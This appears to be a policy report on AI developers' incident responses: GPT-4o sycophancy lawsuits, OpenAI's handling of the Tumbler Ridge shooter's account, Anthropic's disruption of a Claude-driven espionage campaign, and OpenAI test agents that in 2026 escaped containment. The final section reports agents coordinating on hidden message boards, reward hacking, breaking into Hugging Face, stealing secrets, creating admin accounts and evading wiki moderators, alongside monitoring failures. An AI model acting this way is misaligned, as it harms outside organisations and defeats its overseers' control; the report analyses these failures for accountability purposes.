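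Seven more suits followed in November. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) quotes the plaintiffs' lawyers, who allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early "despite internal warnings" that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative. This goes further than OpenAI's admission that it overruled its testers on one update, because it concerns the model itself, which launched in May 2024. The plaintiffs also say that OpenAI failed to warn consumers. Tech Observer reports that another plaintiff, Paul Hebert, who claims psychological harm from using ChatGPT in 2025, complained of "institutional silence" afterwards.

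California's courts are handling many of these claims together. On February 3, 2026, a judge coordinated 12 cases, a move OpenAI supported and the Raine family opposed (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order re*, 2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that a new judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, well before any trial. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October and expected them to join the same proceeding. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate case about a man who killed his mother and then himself.

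Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse the company of deception, saying it presented its products as safe when they were harmful. In their complaints, the states cite whistleblowers and other insiders as evidence that OpenAI should have known of the dangers, and accuse it of rushing from one release to the next without enough testing.

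These are all still allegations. But the plaintiffs are seeking internal records and testimony from company witnesses, so the coordinated cases could reveal evidence that OpenAI's review left out. If messages from the Model Behavior team's Slack channel become public, they would show how clearly the testers had identified the problem before the launch.

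## Dangerous users: the Tumbler Ridge account and the 2025 hacking campaign

In June 2025, OpenAI closed the account of a ChatGPT user who might have intended to hurt people, but it did not tell the police. The following February, the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a mining town of about 2,400 in British Columbia.

In September 2025, Anthropic found hackers using its model Claude against companies and government agencies. It was in contact with the authorities within about ten days. Both developers could choose whether to tell anyone.

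### The account OpenAI closed

OpenAI's automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). Over several days she had described scenarios involving gun violence, people familiar with the matter said in The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Human reviewers then had to decide whether the account had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police, according to a letter to Canada's AI minister from O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy. OpenAI banned the account for breaking its rules.

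The Wall Street Journal reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert Canadian police, and that some of them thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to do it. The leaders decided against it, and a spokeswoman later said the activity had not met OpenAI's criteria, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The company also weighed users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family.

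OpenAI therefore had a threshold, human reviewers and a way to escalate cases to senior leaders, a more complete procedure than it had for sycophancy two months earlier. The threshold was the weak point. The attack was eight months away, so a strict test of imminence would have excluded the account even if the reviewers had correctly judged that its owner was dangerous. OpenAI may also have applied the test more narrowly than the spokeswoman's wording suggests. O'Leary wrote that reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning", and a person can be a serious risk before making any plan.

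Outsiders can't yet tell whether the decision was reasonable, because they haven't seen the messages. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked for them without success. In OpenAI's favour, US prosecutors allege that Van Rootselaar discussed preparations with a man in Washington state from November 2025, months after the ban, so there may have been no plan to find in June. But the province, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that she used ChatGPT to plan the attack and that executives including Sam Altman overruled a recommendation to contact the police. No court has tested either account yet.

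The reviewers also lacked information that the police had. Officers had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. An officer who knew this might have read a description of gun violence very differently from a reviewer in San Francisco. A referral still might not have prevented the shooting, since the police had returned the guns to their lawful owner despite what they already knew.

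### When the police heard, and what changed

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting on February 10, 2026, as an RCMP spokesman confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI describes the contact as proactive. According to the British Columbia government, as reported by the outlet Seek Your Sounds, company representatives met provincial officials on February 11, at a meeting arranged before the shooting, and did not mention the shooter's account. The government also said that OpenAI asked the province for a contact at the RCMP the next day.

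The police named the shooter around the time of that meeting, so those present may not have known about the account. The request for a contact is harder to excuse, because OpenAI had a policy of referring dangerous users to the police but was asking another government whom to call two days after a mass shooting.

After Van Rootselaar's name became public, OpenAI also discovered that she had used a second account, which it shared with the police. The company already had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it had missed her.

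Federal ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa on February 24 and threatened legislation if the company did not change its practices quickly, according to The Logic. Two days later O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time, and that mental health and behavioural experts were helping with difficult cases. OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. According to O'Leary, OpenAI would have referred the June account under the new criteria.

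OpenAI had begun revising its criteria "several months" before the letter, apparently while Van Rootselaar was still planning. O'Leary mentions no review of accounts that OpenAI had already banned under the older, stricter test. Such a review would have been a natural step, and it would have taken fairly little work if it covered only cases that had divided the staff. It might have brought the June account back to reviewers' attention before February.

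In April, Altman apologised in a letter to the town's newspaper for not alerting the authorities (Fortune, 2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW. That month OpenAI also published its current procedure in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Automated systems flag an account, trained staff read the conversation in context, and a small number of cases are investigated further using structured criteria. If the investigation finds an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. The company has kept the words "imminent" and "credible" but changed how its staff interpret them. It has not published the criteria, named who makes the final decision or set a deadline for making it.

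In June 2026 Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, which would regulate chatbots as well as social media. The Government of Canada's backgrounder on the bill (2026) lists duties to assess and reduce risks, protect children, accept complaints and publish safety plans, which a new Digital Safety Commission would enforce. It lists no duty to refer dangerous users to the police. Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that Sharma said the province had asked for one. In September she also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026). The bill was still before Parliament in October.

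The New York Times (2026) reports that victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April and survivors filed 30 more in September, all contending that OpenAI could or should have acted. British Columbia filed its own suit in California the same month. If the plaintiffs win, developers could face something close to a duty to refer before any legislature enacts one.

### How Anthropic handled the hacking campaign

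In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity by users of Claude Code, its programming tool. Its investigators concluded with high confidence that the users belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company began investigating at once. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It disclosed the campaign publicly on November 13, about eight weeks after first detecting it. In the full report, Anthropic adds that it told industry partners, improved the software that flags malicious activity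 and began building systems to detect such campaigns earlier.

| | Tumbler Ridge account | Hacking campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | June 2025 | Mid-September 2025 |
| Bans | June 2025; OpenAI found a second account after the shooting | Over the next ten days |
| Notice to authorities | After the shooting in February 2026 | During the same ten days |
| Notice to victims | No record of any before the attack | During the same ten days, "as appropriate" |
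| Disclosure to the public | February 2026, in statements to the press | November 13, 2025, in a company report |

This was a much fuller response than a ban alone, though nearly all of the evidence for it comes from Anthropic. The company did not name the victims or the authorities, give the date it notified each one, or explain when notice was "appropriate". Readers can't tell whether it warned organisations that the group attacked without success. Anthropic also gives no start date for the campaign, so readers can't work out how long the hackers operated before anyone noticed them.

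Banning accounts one by one over ten days also risked alerting the group while it still had other accounts. Waiting until the investigators had found every account would have avoided this, but the break-ins would have continued in the meantime. Anthropic chose to ban each account when it found it, as Microsoft's guidance would recommend.

### Why one company told the authorities and the other did not

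Anthropic could see crimes in progress and check whether a break-in had succeeded, whereas OpenAI had to predict what a person would do from their descriptions of violence. Many people write about shootings because they are frightened, angry or working on a novel, and very few of them ever shoot anyone.

Anthropic could also identify victims, and a company that learns of an intruder can change its passwords and search its network even if no one is arrested. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI knew of no intended victim in June 2025, so it could have alerted only the police, who could have intervened only with the user.

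A mistake would also have done much less harm in the hacking case. If Anthropic had wrongly warned a bank, the bank's security staff would have lost some time. A wrong warning about a troubled teenager could send armed officers to a family's door. OpenAI gave considerable weight to that possibility and was right to treat it as a real harm. But it weighed the risks of reporting and not reporting with little information about the household, and the police had more information.

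Anthropic also had an established route for sending warnings, which is easier when the recipient has already agreed to receive them. Cybersecurity companies and government agencies have exchanged warnings about attackers for decades, and Anthropic has a threat intelligence team whose work includes investigating misuse. OpenAI, by contrast, had no direct contact with Canadian police for cases involving violent users until ministers asked for one.

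Commercial interest probably also favored publicizing foreign spying over reporting a customer to the police. A report on foreign spies makes a developer look vigilant, while a police report about a customer reminds other customers that staff may read what they type. Nothing published shows that this influenced OpenAI's decision, but as long as companies decide for themselves when to report, people will have reason to suspect that commercial interest plays a part.

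### What a ban achieves

A ban stops one account from using one company's model, and how much that helps depends on how much the model was contributing. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in the hacking campaign, so closing the accounts took away most of the group's capacity, at least for a while. Van Rootselaar did not need ChatGPT to carry out a shooting, and closing her account did not remove the guns, her grievances or the other websites where she posted about violence.

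Even in the hacking case, banning accounts was not enough. Anthropic found signs that the group had given other teams its access to some victims' networks. Those teams would have kept that access after the last Claude account was closed. Only the victims could remove it, so they had to be told.

A banned user can also come back. OpenAI now says it may close a user's other accounts and try to prevent new ones. This is worthwhile, but it depends on recognising the person, and someone who uses a different email address, device and payment card may look like a new customer.

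Moving to another provider is even easier. The next company may get no warning, because the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement does not clearly cover violent customers. People can also run open-weight models on their own computers, where no provider can ban them. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September, as attackers turned to cheap open models and illicitly resold access.

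A ban also stops the developer from seeing what the user does next. If Van Rootselaar had kept the first account, OpenAI might have seen her messages become more specific. That is a poor reason to let a dangerous person keep using a model, but it means the time of the ban is often the developer's last good chance to pass on what it knows. If a company bans someone for violence and tells nobody, it protects its own service but leaves everyone else about as exposed as before.

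### The arguments over a duty to refer

Supporters of a legal duty can point out that when referral was voluntary, employees warned their leaders and were overruled, under a threshold that the company had written and later loosened. A law could set a common threshold for every developer, which no company could quietly raise. It could also protect employees who want to make a referral when their managers do not.

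The better argument for a duty to refer is that developers and police hold different information. A developer sees the conversation but knows little about the person's life, while the police can't see the conversation but may know about earlier calls, threats and weapons. Each set of information may not seem alarming on its own, and a duty to refer would bring the two together before anyone had to be certain that the person was dangerous.

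CIPPIC, an internet law clinic at the University of Ottawa, points out that restricting young people's access to chatbots would not settle what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour by a user of any age. Van Rootselaar was 17 when OpenAI banned her and 18 when she attacked the school.

The main objection to mandatory reporting is privacy. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University argues that it would make companies monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that is in tension with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. OpenAI already scans conversations and has staff read some of them, so part of this intrusion occurs without a law. According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, the company publicly confirmed in 2025 that these reviews could lead to a police referral. But a legal duty would extend the monitoring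 to companies that now do less of it, and the state would be requiring it.

Bill C-34 raises a constitutional question even without requiring reports to the police. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's effects on rights, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill potentially engages. Adding a reporting requirement would make that question harder.

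People might also stop confiding in chatbots, including people whom a calm answer or a helpline number would have helped. Police visits can go badly, especially for someone in a mental health crisis, and communities that police already watch closely would probably bear more than their share of the mistakes. A company penalized for every missed threat but not for false reports would have a strong incentive to report too much.

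The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy also objects that referral is a last resort, used only once harm is imminent, and would rather rely on safer design and earlier risk assessment. Referrals do come late, but safer design would not have told anyone in Tumbler Ridge about an account that OpenAI had already found, and a legislature can require both safer design and referral.

### Why most alarms would be false

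The worry about false alarms is partly arithmetic, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users in one country, 10 of whom are planning serious violence. An automated detector catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, which would be impressive for a judgement about human intentions.

The detector finds 9 of the 10 planners. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,990 users, or about 10,000 people. Only 9 of the 10,009 flagged users, less than one in a thousand, are real threats. In general, the chance that a flagged user is dangerous is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of users who are dangerous, *s* is the share of dangerous users the detector catches, and *f* is the share of harmless users it flags. When *p* is one in a million, even a very small *f* means that most flagged users are harmless.

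Human review changes the results considerably. Suppose strict reviewers dismiss 99% of the false alarms but also one of the nine real threats, while more cautious reviewers dismiss only 90% of the false alarms and none of the real threats.

| Rule for referral | Real threats referred | Harmless people referred | Share of referrals that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send every automated flag | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
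| Strict human review | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| Cautious human review | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Under all three rules, most of the people referred are harmless, but their number varies a hundredfold. Moving from strict to cautious review catches one more person planning an attack and refers 900 more harmless people. Whether this is worth it depends on what happens to those 900 people. Nine hundred quick checks of police records might be justified if they prevented a school shooting, but 900 armed visits would probably injure someone.

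The results also depend on how many users are planners, which nobody knows. If there were 100 among the 10 million users instead of 10, strict review would refer 80 real threats and 100 harmless people, so 44% of referrals would be correct. OpenAI has not published the error rates of its detector or its reviewers, so outsiders can't replace these invented figures with real ones.

The arithmetic is a strong argument against forwarding every flag to the police, but a much weaker one against referring Van Rootselaar's account. Human reviewers had already read it, about a dozen employees had debated it, and some of them wanted to call the police. A duty to refer only cases that reach that stage would produce far fewer false referrals than a duty to refer everything the detector flags. It would still need a safeguard to stop companies from avoiding it by sending fewer cases to review.

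### What therapists and banks have to do

Therapists already face a version of this problem. In 1969 a patient at the University of California told a psychologist that he intended to kill a woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain the patient. They questioned him and let him go, nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, this could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps.

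Many US states adopted some form of the duty, and California later limited its version to serious threats against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. Canada's Supreme Court set similar limits in *Smith v. Jones* (1999), allowing a psychiatrist to break confidentiality over a clear and imminent risk of serious injury or death to an identifiable person or group. A duty copied from these rules might not have covered the June account, since no target is publicly known. OpenAI's revised criteria are broader than the therapists' rule because they don't require the user to name a target.

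The comparison with therapists has limits. A therapist has met the patient, can ask what a remark meant and can arrange another appointment, while a developer may not know the user's real name and can't easily tell a confession from a short story. Developers also have to make these judgements about millions of users, while a therapist makes them about dozens of patients.

The duty to warn may have backfired even among therapists. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared US states over time and found that mandatory duty-to-warn laws increased homicides by about 5%. This may be because patients stopped disclosing violent thoughts, or because therapists avoided patients who might have them. A comparison of states can't show whether either happened, and one study should not settle the matter, but it gives some support to the fear that people would stop confiding.

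Banks operate on a scale closer to that of AI developers. A US bank must generally file a suspicious activity report when it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, normally within 30 days. The bank may not tell the customer, and the law protects it from being sued for filing. Banks therefore have a written trigger, a deadline, a known recipient and legal cover for a report made in error, all of which OpenAI lacked in June 2025.

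They have also produced an enormous number of reports, about 4.6 million to FinCEN in fiscal year 2023. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks and wants lighter rules, surveyed 19 institutions and found that they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 reports in 2017. At the median bank, about 4% of reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement. That figure doesn't count investigators who search the database years later without contacting the bank. Still, many reports and few follow-ups are what one would expect when regulators punish banks for failing to file reports but rarely for filing unnecessary ones. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) shows formally how high fines can make reports less informative, because banks stop separating the serious cases from the rest.

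An unnecessary bank report usually sits in a database, and the customer may never learn of it. A report of planned violence, even a false one, can't wait there, because such reports are useful only if someone acts on them soon. Whoever receives them therefore needs to be able to sort them quickly and check them against police records before sending anyone to a person's home. Canadian officials and OpenAI reportedly discussed a similar arrangement after the shooting. According to CIPPIC, they discussed protocols under which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations and decide whether to notify the police. That would take the decision away from company executives, but it would also show private conversations to more outsiders. The Digital Safety Commission proposed in Bill C-34 would not fill this role as the government describes it, because it would handle complaints about whether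 services are meeting their obligations, not warnings about their users.

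## OpenAI's test models and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal test of their hacking skills left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The intrusion was comparable to that of the hackers Anthropic had banned ten months earlier for deliberately misusing its model, but this time no bad actor was involved. OpenAI did not intend the intrusion and learned of it only after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

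On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline that gives the times of many events to the minute. A companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), discusses the company's failings more frankly. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a review of what the models had done, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

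The models were working as agents, meaning each pursued its task over many steps without a person directing it. The table follows OpenAI's timeline, which uses Coordinated Universal Time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and agents reaching the internet without permission | Its accounts describe no action | About 40 days until OpenAI opened a security incident |
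| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | 8 days until the security incident, 14 until the intrusion |
| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline and rebuilt it | 2 days until tests resumed |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because it did not know | 8 days from the start of the intrusion to the next alert |
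| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the attack | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its data was safe | 4 days until OpenAI made the link |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool raised another alert | Began stopping the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| July 20 | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack | Told Hugging Face | Same day; 1 day until public disclosure |

### Three warnings in six weeks

OpenAI had meant many of the agents to work alone and offline. In late May an internal team saw one of them using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another, and noticed agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or its significance. The company has not said which team this was, whether it reported what it saw, or to whom. If one group knew something in May that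 another group needed in July but didn't have, OpenAI most likely lacked a channel for passing such findings between teams.

The team may have let the matter pass because it looked like another routine bug. Models often find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended, and OpenAI describes fixing these as a constant effort. Waiting was riskier than usual, though, because OpenAI was training new models throughout May and June, including the one that later led the intrusion. The company found afterwards that unauthorised messages had become more frequent over a training run that contributed to that model. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that training had also sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by unintended methods. Each week without a response may have made the model more inclined to behave this way.

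The June 27 alert reached people whose job was to respond. They traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using the message board and moving through OpenAI's internal network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff then "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". The report gives no reason for this advice.

Staff may have let the test continue because they expect strange network traffic during a hacking test. But the responders had already established that agents were cooperating across a boundary, and stopping would have caused little disruption because no customer relied on the test. The staff seem to have lacked a trigger, meaning a written rule that this kind of behaviour stops a run regardless of what the person on call thinks. This is an inference, but OpenAI's new protocol supports it, since the company is now writing escalation triggers for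 behaviours that include unauthorised coordination between agents.

Decision rights may also have been missing. The word "advised" leaves open who decided. In O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical, the night team had written permission to shut the model down. OpenAI's accounts don't show whether its on-call staff had similar permission on June 27, or whether anyone more senior heard about the alert.

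The agents' activity grew so heavy that it knocked out an internal software service late on July 4. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI opened a security incident, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running early on July 6, and the same day OpenAI told the software's maker, JFrog, about the flaw the agents had exploited. Hacking tests resumed on July 7.

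This was a quick and competent response to a break-in. OpenAI repaired the software, as it would have after an attack by an outsider. But the attack came from OpenAI's own agents, and two days later it gave them the same kind of test again, with some tasks that may have been impossible to solve. The agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8.

The early restart suggests that OpenAI had not settled who may decide when a system returns to use. The formal authorisation that O'Brien and colleagues recommend would normally require somebody to explain why the problem won't recur. OpenAI names no one who approved the July 7 restart, and it concedes that staff did not yet understand what the agents' behaviour meant for containing or aligning them. Staff could not find out why the models had attacked the software just by patching it.

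By July 5, at least two groups at OpenAI knew about the message board. The May team had seen it, and the June 27 responders had traced their alert to it. OpenAI mentions only the May observation when it explains what the July leaders did not know. OpenAI's own timeline implies that the leaders also did not know what the June responders had found. This is harder to understand, because the June responders and the July leaders were presumably part of the same incident response operation and were dealing with the same test eight days apart.

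An earlier account in Fortune (2026) made the July response sound more deliberate. After OpenAI staff spoke at the Black Hat security conference in August, the magazine reported that the company had discovered the agents' messages in early July and revoked the agents' ability to post. OpenAI wrote in its later post that the rebuild cleared the message board as a side effect.

All three of OpenAI's alerts came on weekends, on June 27, July 5 and July 19, and someone investigated each time, so the on-call rotations that OpenAI had described to the Future of Life Institute appear to have worked. The problems in June and early July came from what the people on call knew and what the rules required them to do.

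### Eight days without an alarm

Between July 11 and 13, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data, according to OpenAI. OpenAI received no alert that this was happening. Its next alert came just over eight days after the intrusion began and was about unusual activity inside its own network. Staff discovered the connection to Hugging Face while investigating that activity.

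OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work. It had not applied them to these tests, where they could have helped. According to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that it often ran several tests at once, producing so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify any. The technical report later confirmed the story's central point, that OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until about a week after the intrusion ended.

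OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour after the incident, so the monitor could be expected to do well on this case. An earlier page would also have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the agents, and OpenAI had let the test continue after receiving an alert two weeks before the breach.

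Hugging Face's announcement on July 16 gave OpenAI another chance to consider whether its own agents were involved. Hugging Face described an attack by "an autonomous AI agent system" that appeared to use security research software. OpenAI was running hacking tests on autonomous agents, and agents in one of those tests had taken over an internal service less than two weeks before. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer checking on its own data. Its accounts don't describe any check of whether its agents might be responsible.

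The connection looks more obvious now than it would have then. Many groups can run hacking agents, and Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it. But Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, later wrote that the company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Hugging Face also found an address belonging to OpenAI during its investigation, though OpenAI does not say when. If it was before July 17, the two companies were in contact while each had some of the information needed to trace the attack to OpenAI.

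A standing rule could have closed this gap by requiring developers that test hacking agents to check their own recent runs whenever someone reports an attack by an unidentified AI system, and to share technical traces with the victim. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement would not have covered this exchange, because Hugging Face is not a member of the Forum. The Hugging Face intrusion was over by July 17, but linking it to OpenAI sooner might have prevented the worst of what OpenAI's agents did to the company's own network on July 19.

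### How Hugging Face detected and handled the attack

Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The post appeared on a Thursday, so the company probably noticed the intrusion around Monday, July 13, about two days after it began. Hugging Face uses language models to separate security signals from noise, and several correlated signals revealed the attack.

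Hugging Face closed the weakness, removed the attackers from its systems, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company had called the FBI before OpenAI told it whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face also advised all its users to replace their access credentials and promised to contact anyone whose data was affected. All this took about three days after the intrusion ended, and the company published its account before it had finished assessing the damage.

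It is less clear how much of the intrusion Hugging Face itself cut short. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, for reasons it could not determine, and that activity on the message board dropped sharply towards the end of July 13. The attack may have faded partly because the tests were finishing. Hugging Face said it had since improved its alerts so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. As the intrusion took place largely over a weekend, this suggests that its alerts had been slow to reach a person.

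AI developers' own safeguards hindered Hugging Face's investigation. The company wanted to use language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers, and it first tried leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack commands, and they could not distinguish a victim investigating a break-in from a hacker planning one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. It advises others to have such a model ready before an incident. Few organisations have Hugging Face's expertise or hardware, so developers could also give verified responders a quick way past these blocks.

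### Stopping the models

On July 19 OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03, and responders began stopping the hacking tests at 17:37. Between those times, the agents did much of their damage to OpenAI's own systems. At 14:43 they were reading 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from a protected store, including credentials for the monitoring tool. At 16:48 an agent created an administrator account for itself.

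At 12:03 the responders did not yet know which test had caused the alert, so they could have stopped it only by stopping every test. OpenAI would have lost some time and computing power by doing that for an afternoon, but nobody outside research depended on the tests. Microsoft's rule of stopping the harm first would have favoured stopping them all. The delay may have occurred because no rule triggered a shutdown, because nobody had the authority to order one, or because there was no suitable off switch. OpenAI's timeline does not show which, although the company has since said it is building tools to halt tests across the whole organisation.

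Over the next day, responders blocked the test entirely and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. Shutting down the models took longer. By July 23, staff had reported that all work involving the family of internal research models was shut down. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model at the centre of the incident and of models derived from it. On July 29, nine days after linking the models to the attack, OpenAI found and shut down another saved version from the same family.

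OpenAI doesn't explain how the first two of these steps fit together, or why there was still anything to stop on July 25. The discovery on July 29 suggests that OpenAI's inventory of copies was incomplete. A research organisation makes many copies and variants of a model, and the authority to order a shutdown is of limited use if nobody has a full list of what is running. OpenAI eventually moved the copies into restricted storage and, in a statement quoted by Quartz (2026), described the model as "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted".

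OpenAI also acted well beyond the models involved, pausing reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release and moving staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26. The Future of Life Institute had found that OpenAI had weakened or dropped an earlier pledge to pause, but the company did pause in this case, after the harm had happened.

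### Who heard, and when

Once OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. That compares well with the roughly eight weeks Anthropic took to disclose the 2025 hacking campaign, although Anthropic was reporting on criminals and had to warn victims privately first. OpenAI and Hugging Face confirmed the link when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Delangue thanked OpenAI for its cooperation and saw no malicious intent.

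On July 29 OpenAI added that its agents had also accessed four accounts at four other services. The earliest such access in its timeline was on July 9, 20 days before. OpenAI may have told some of the account holders privately sooner, but it gives no dates for those notices. By contrast, it reported the flaw in JFrog's software one day after opening the security incident, because software companies have well-established customs for reporting flaws to one another. OpenAI had no comparable custom to follow for when to warn the owner of an account that its agents had used.

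The slowest known disclosure concerned a German programming wiki. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that independent researchers found OpenAI agents had used the site as a message board for about two months and made more than 15,000 edits. In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, the wiki's volunteer moderators began deleting the pages, and an agent posted instructions for getting around them.

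OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only in September, after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say when it had learned of the incident, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it took to confirm it. The researchers infer that OpenAI knew before the activity ended, because the agents stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses came to the site. Two members of Congress had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask about similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, says that it refused to answer.

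OpenAI argued in its defence that the industry has no standard for disclosing unintended behaviour by models. It is fair to say that no industry standard obliges developers to tell outsiders, but a company can write to a website's moderators without one. Whether existing law required a report is a separate question. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about the wiki.

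On September 16 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which models act against their developers' intentions. It also released six reports of such behaviour from the previous six months alongside the framework. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) covered these reports.

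By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), a Newsroom America article. It was starting with cases where agents might have bypassed security controls, disrupted a service or otherwise harmed a website. OpenAI had also found 53 instances of agents posting user-supplied images to image-hosting sites under unlisted links, and had worked with the hosts to remove most of the images. The article does not mention OpenAI notifying the users who supplied them.

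Starting with the most serious cases is sensible. But OpenAI is reviewing its agents' past activity month by month, backwards from July, so the organisations affected earliest will probably hear last. Some may no longer have the logs needed to check what the agents did.

### What the outside reviewers found

METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour much more closely than OpenAI's response. Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices with access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

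They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had found the board and exchanged over a thousand messages. An organisation that takes days to pass a warning between teams has little chance of containing an incident that grows this fast.

Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned task and joined anyway. Others declined, according to OpenAI, and one wrote in its reasoning that what it saw was "clearly unethical". These written doubts give some support to OpenAI's claim that automated monitoring of the agents' written reasoning would have caught the attack.

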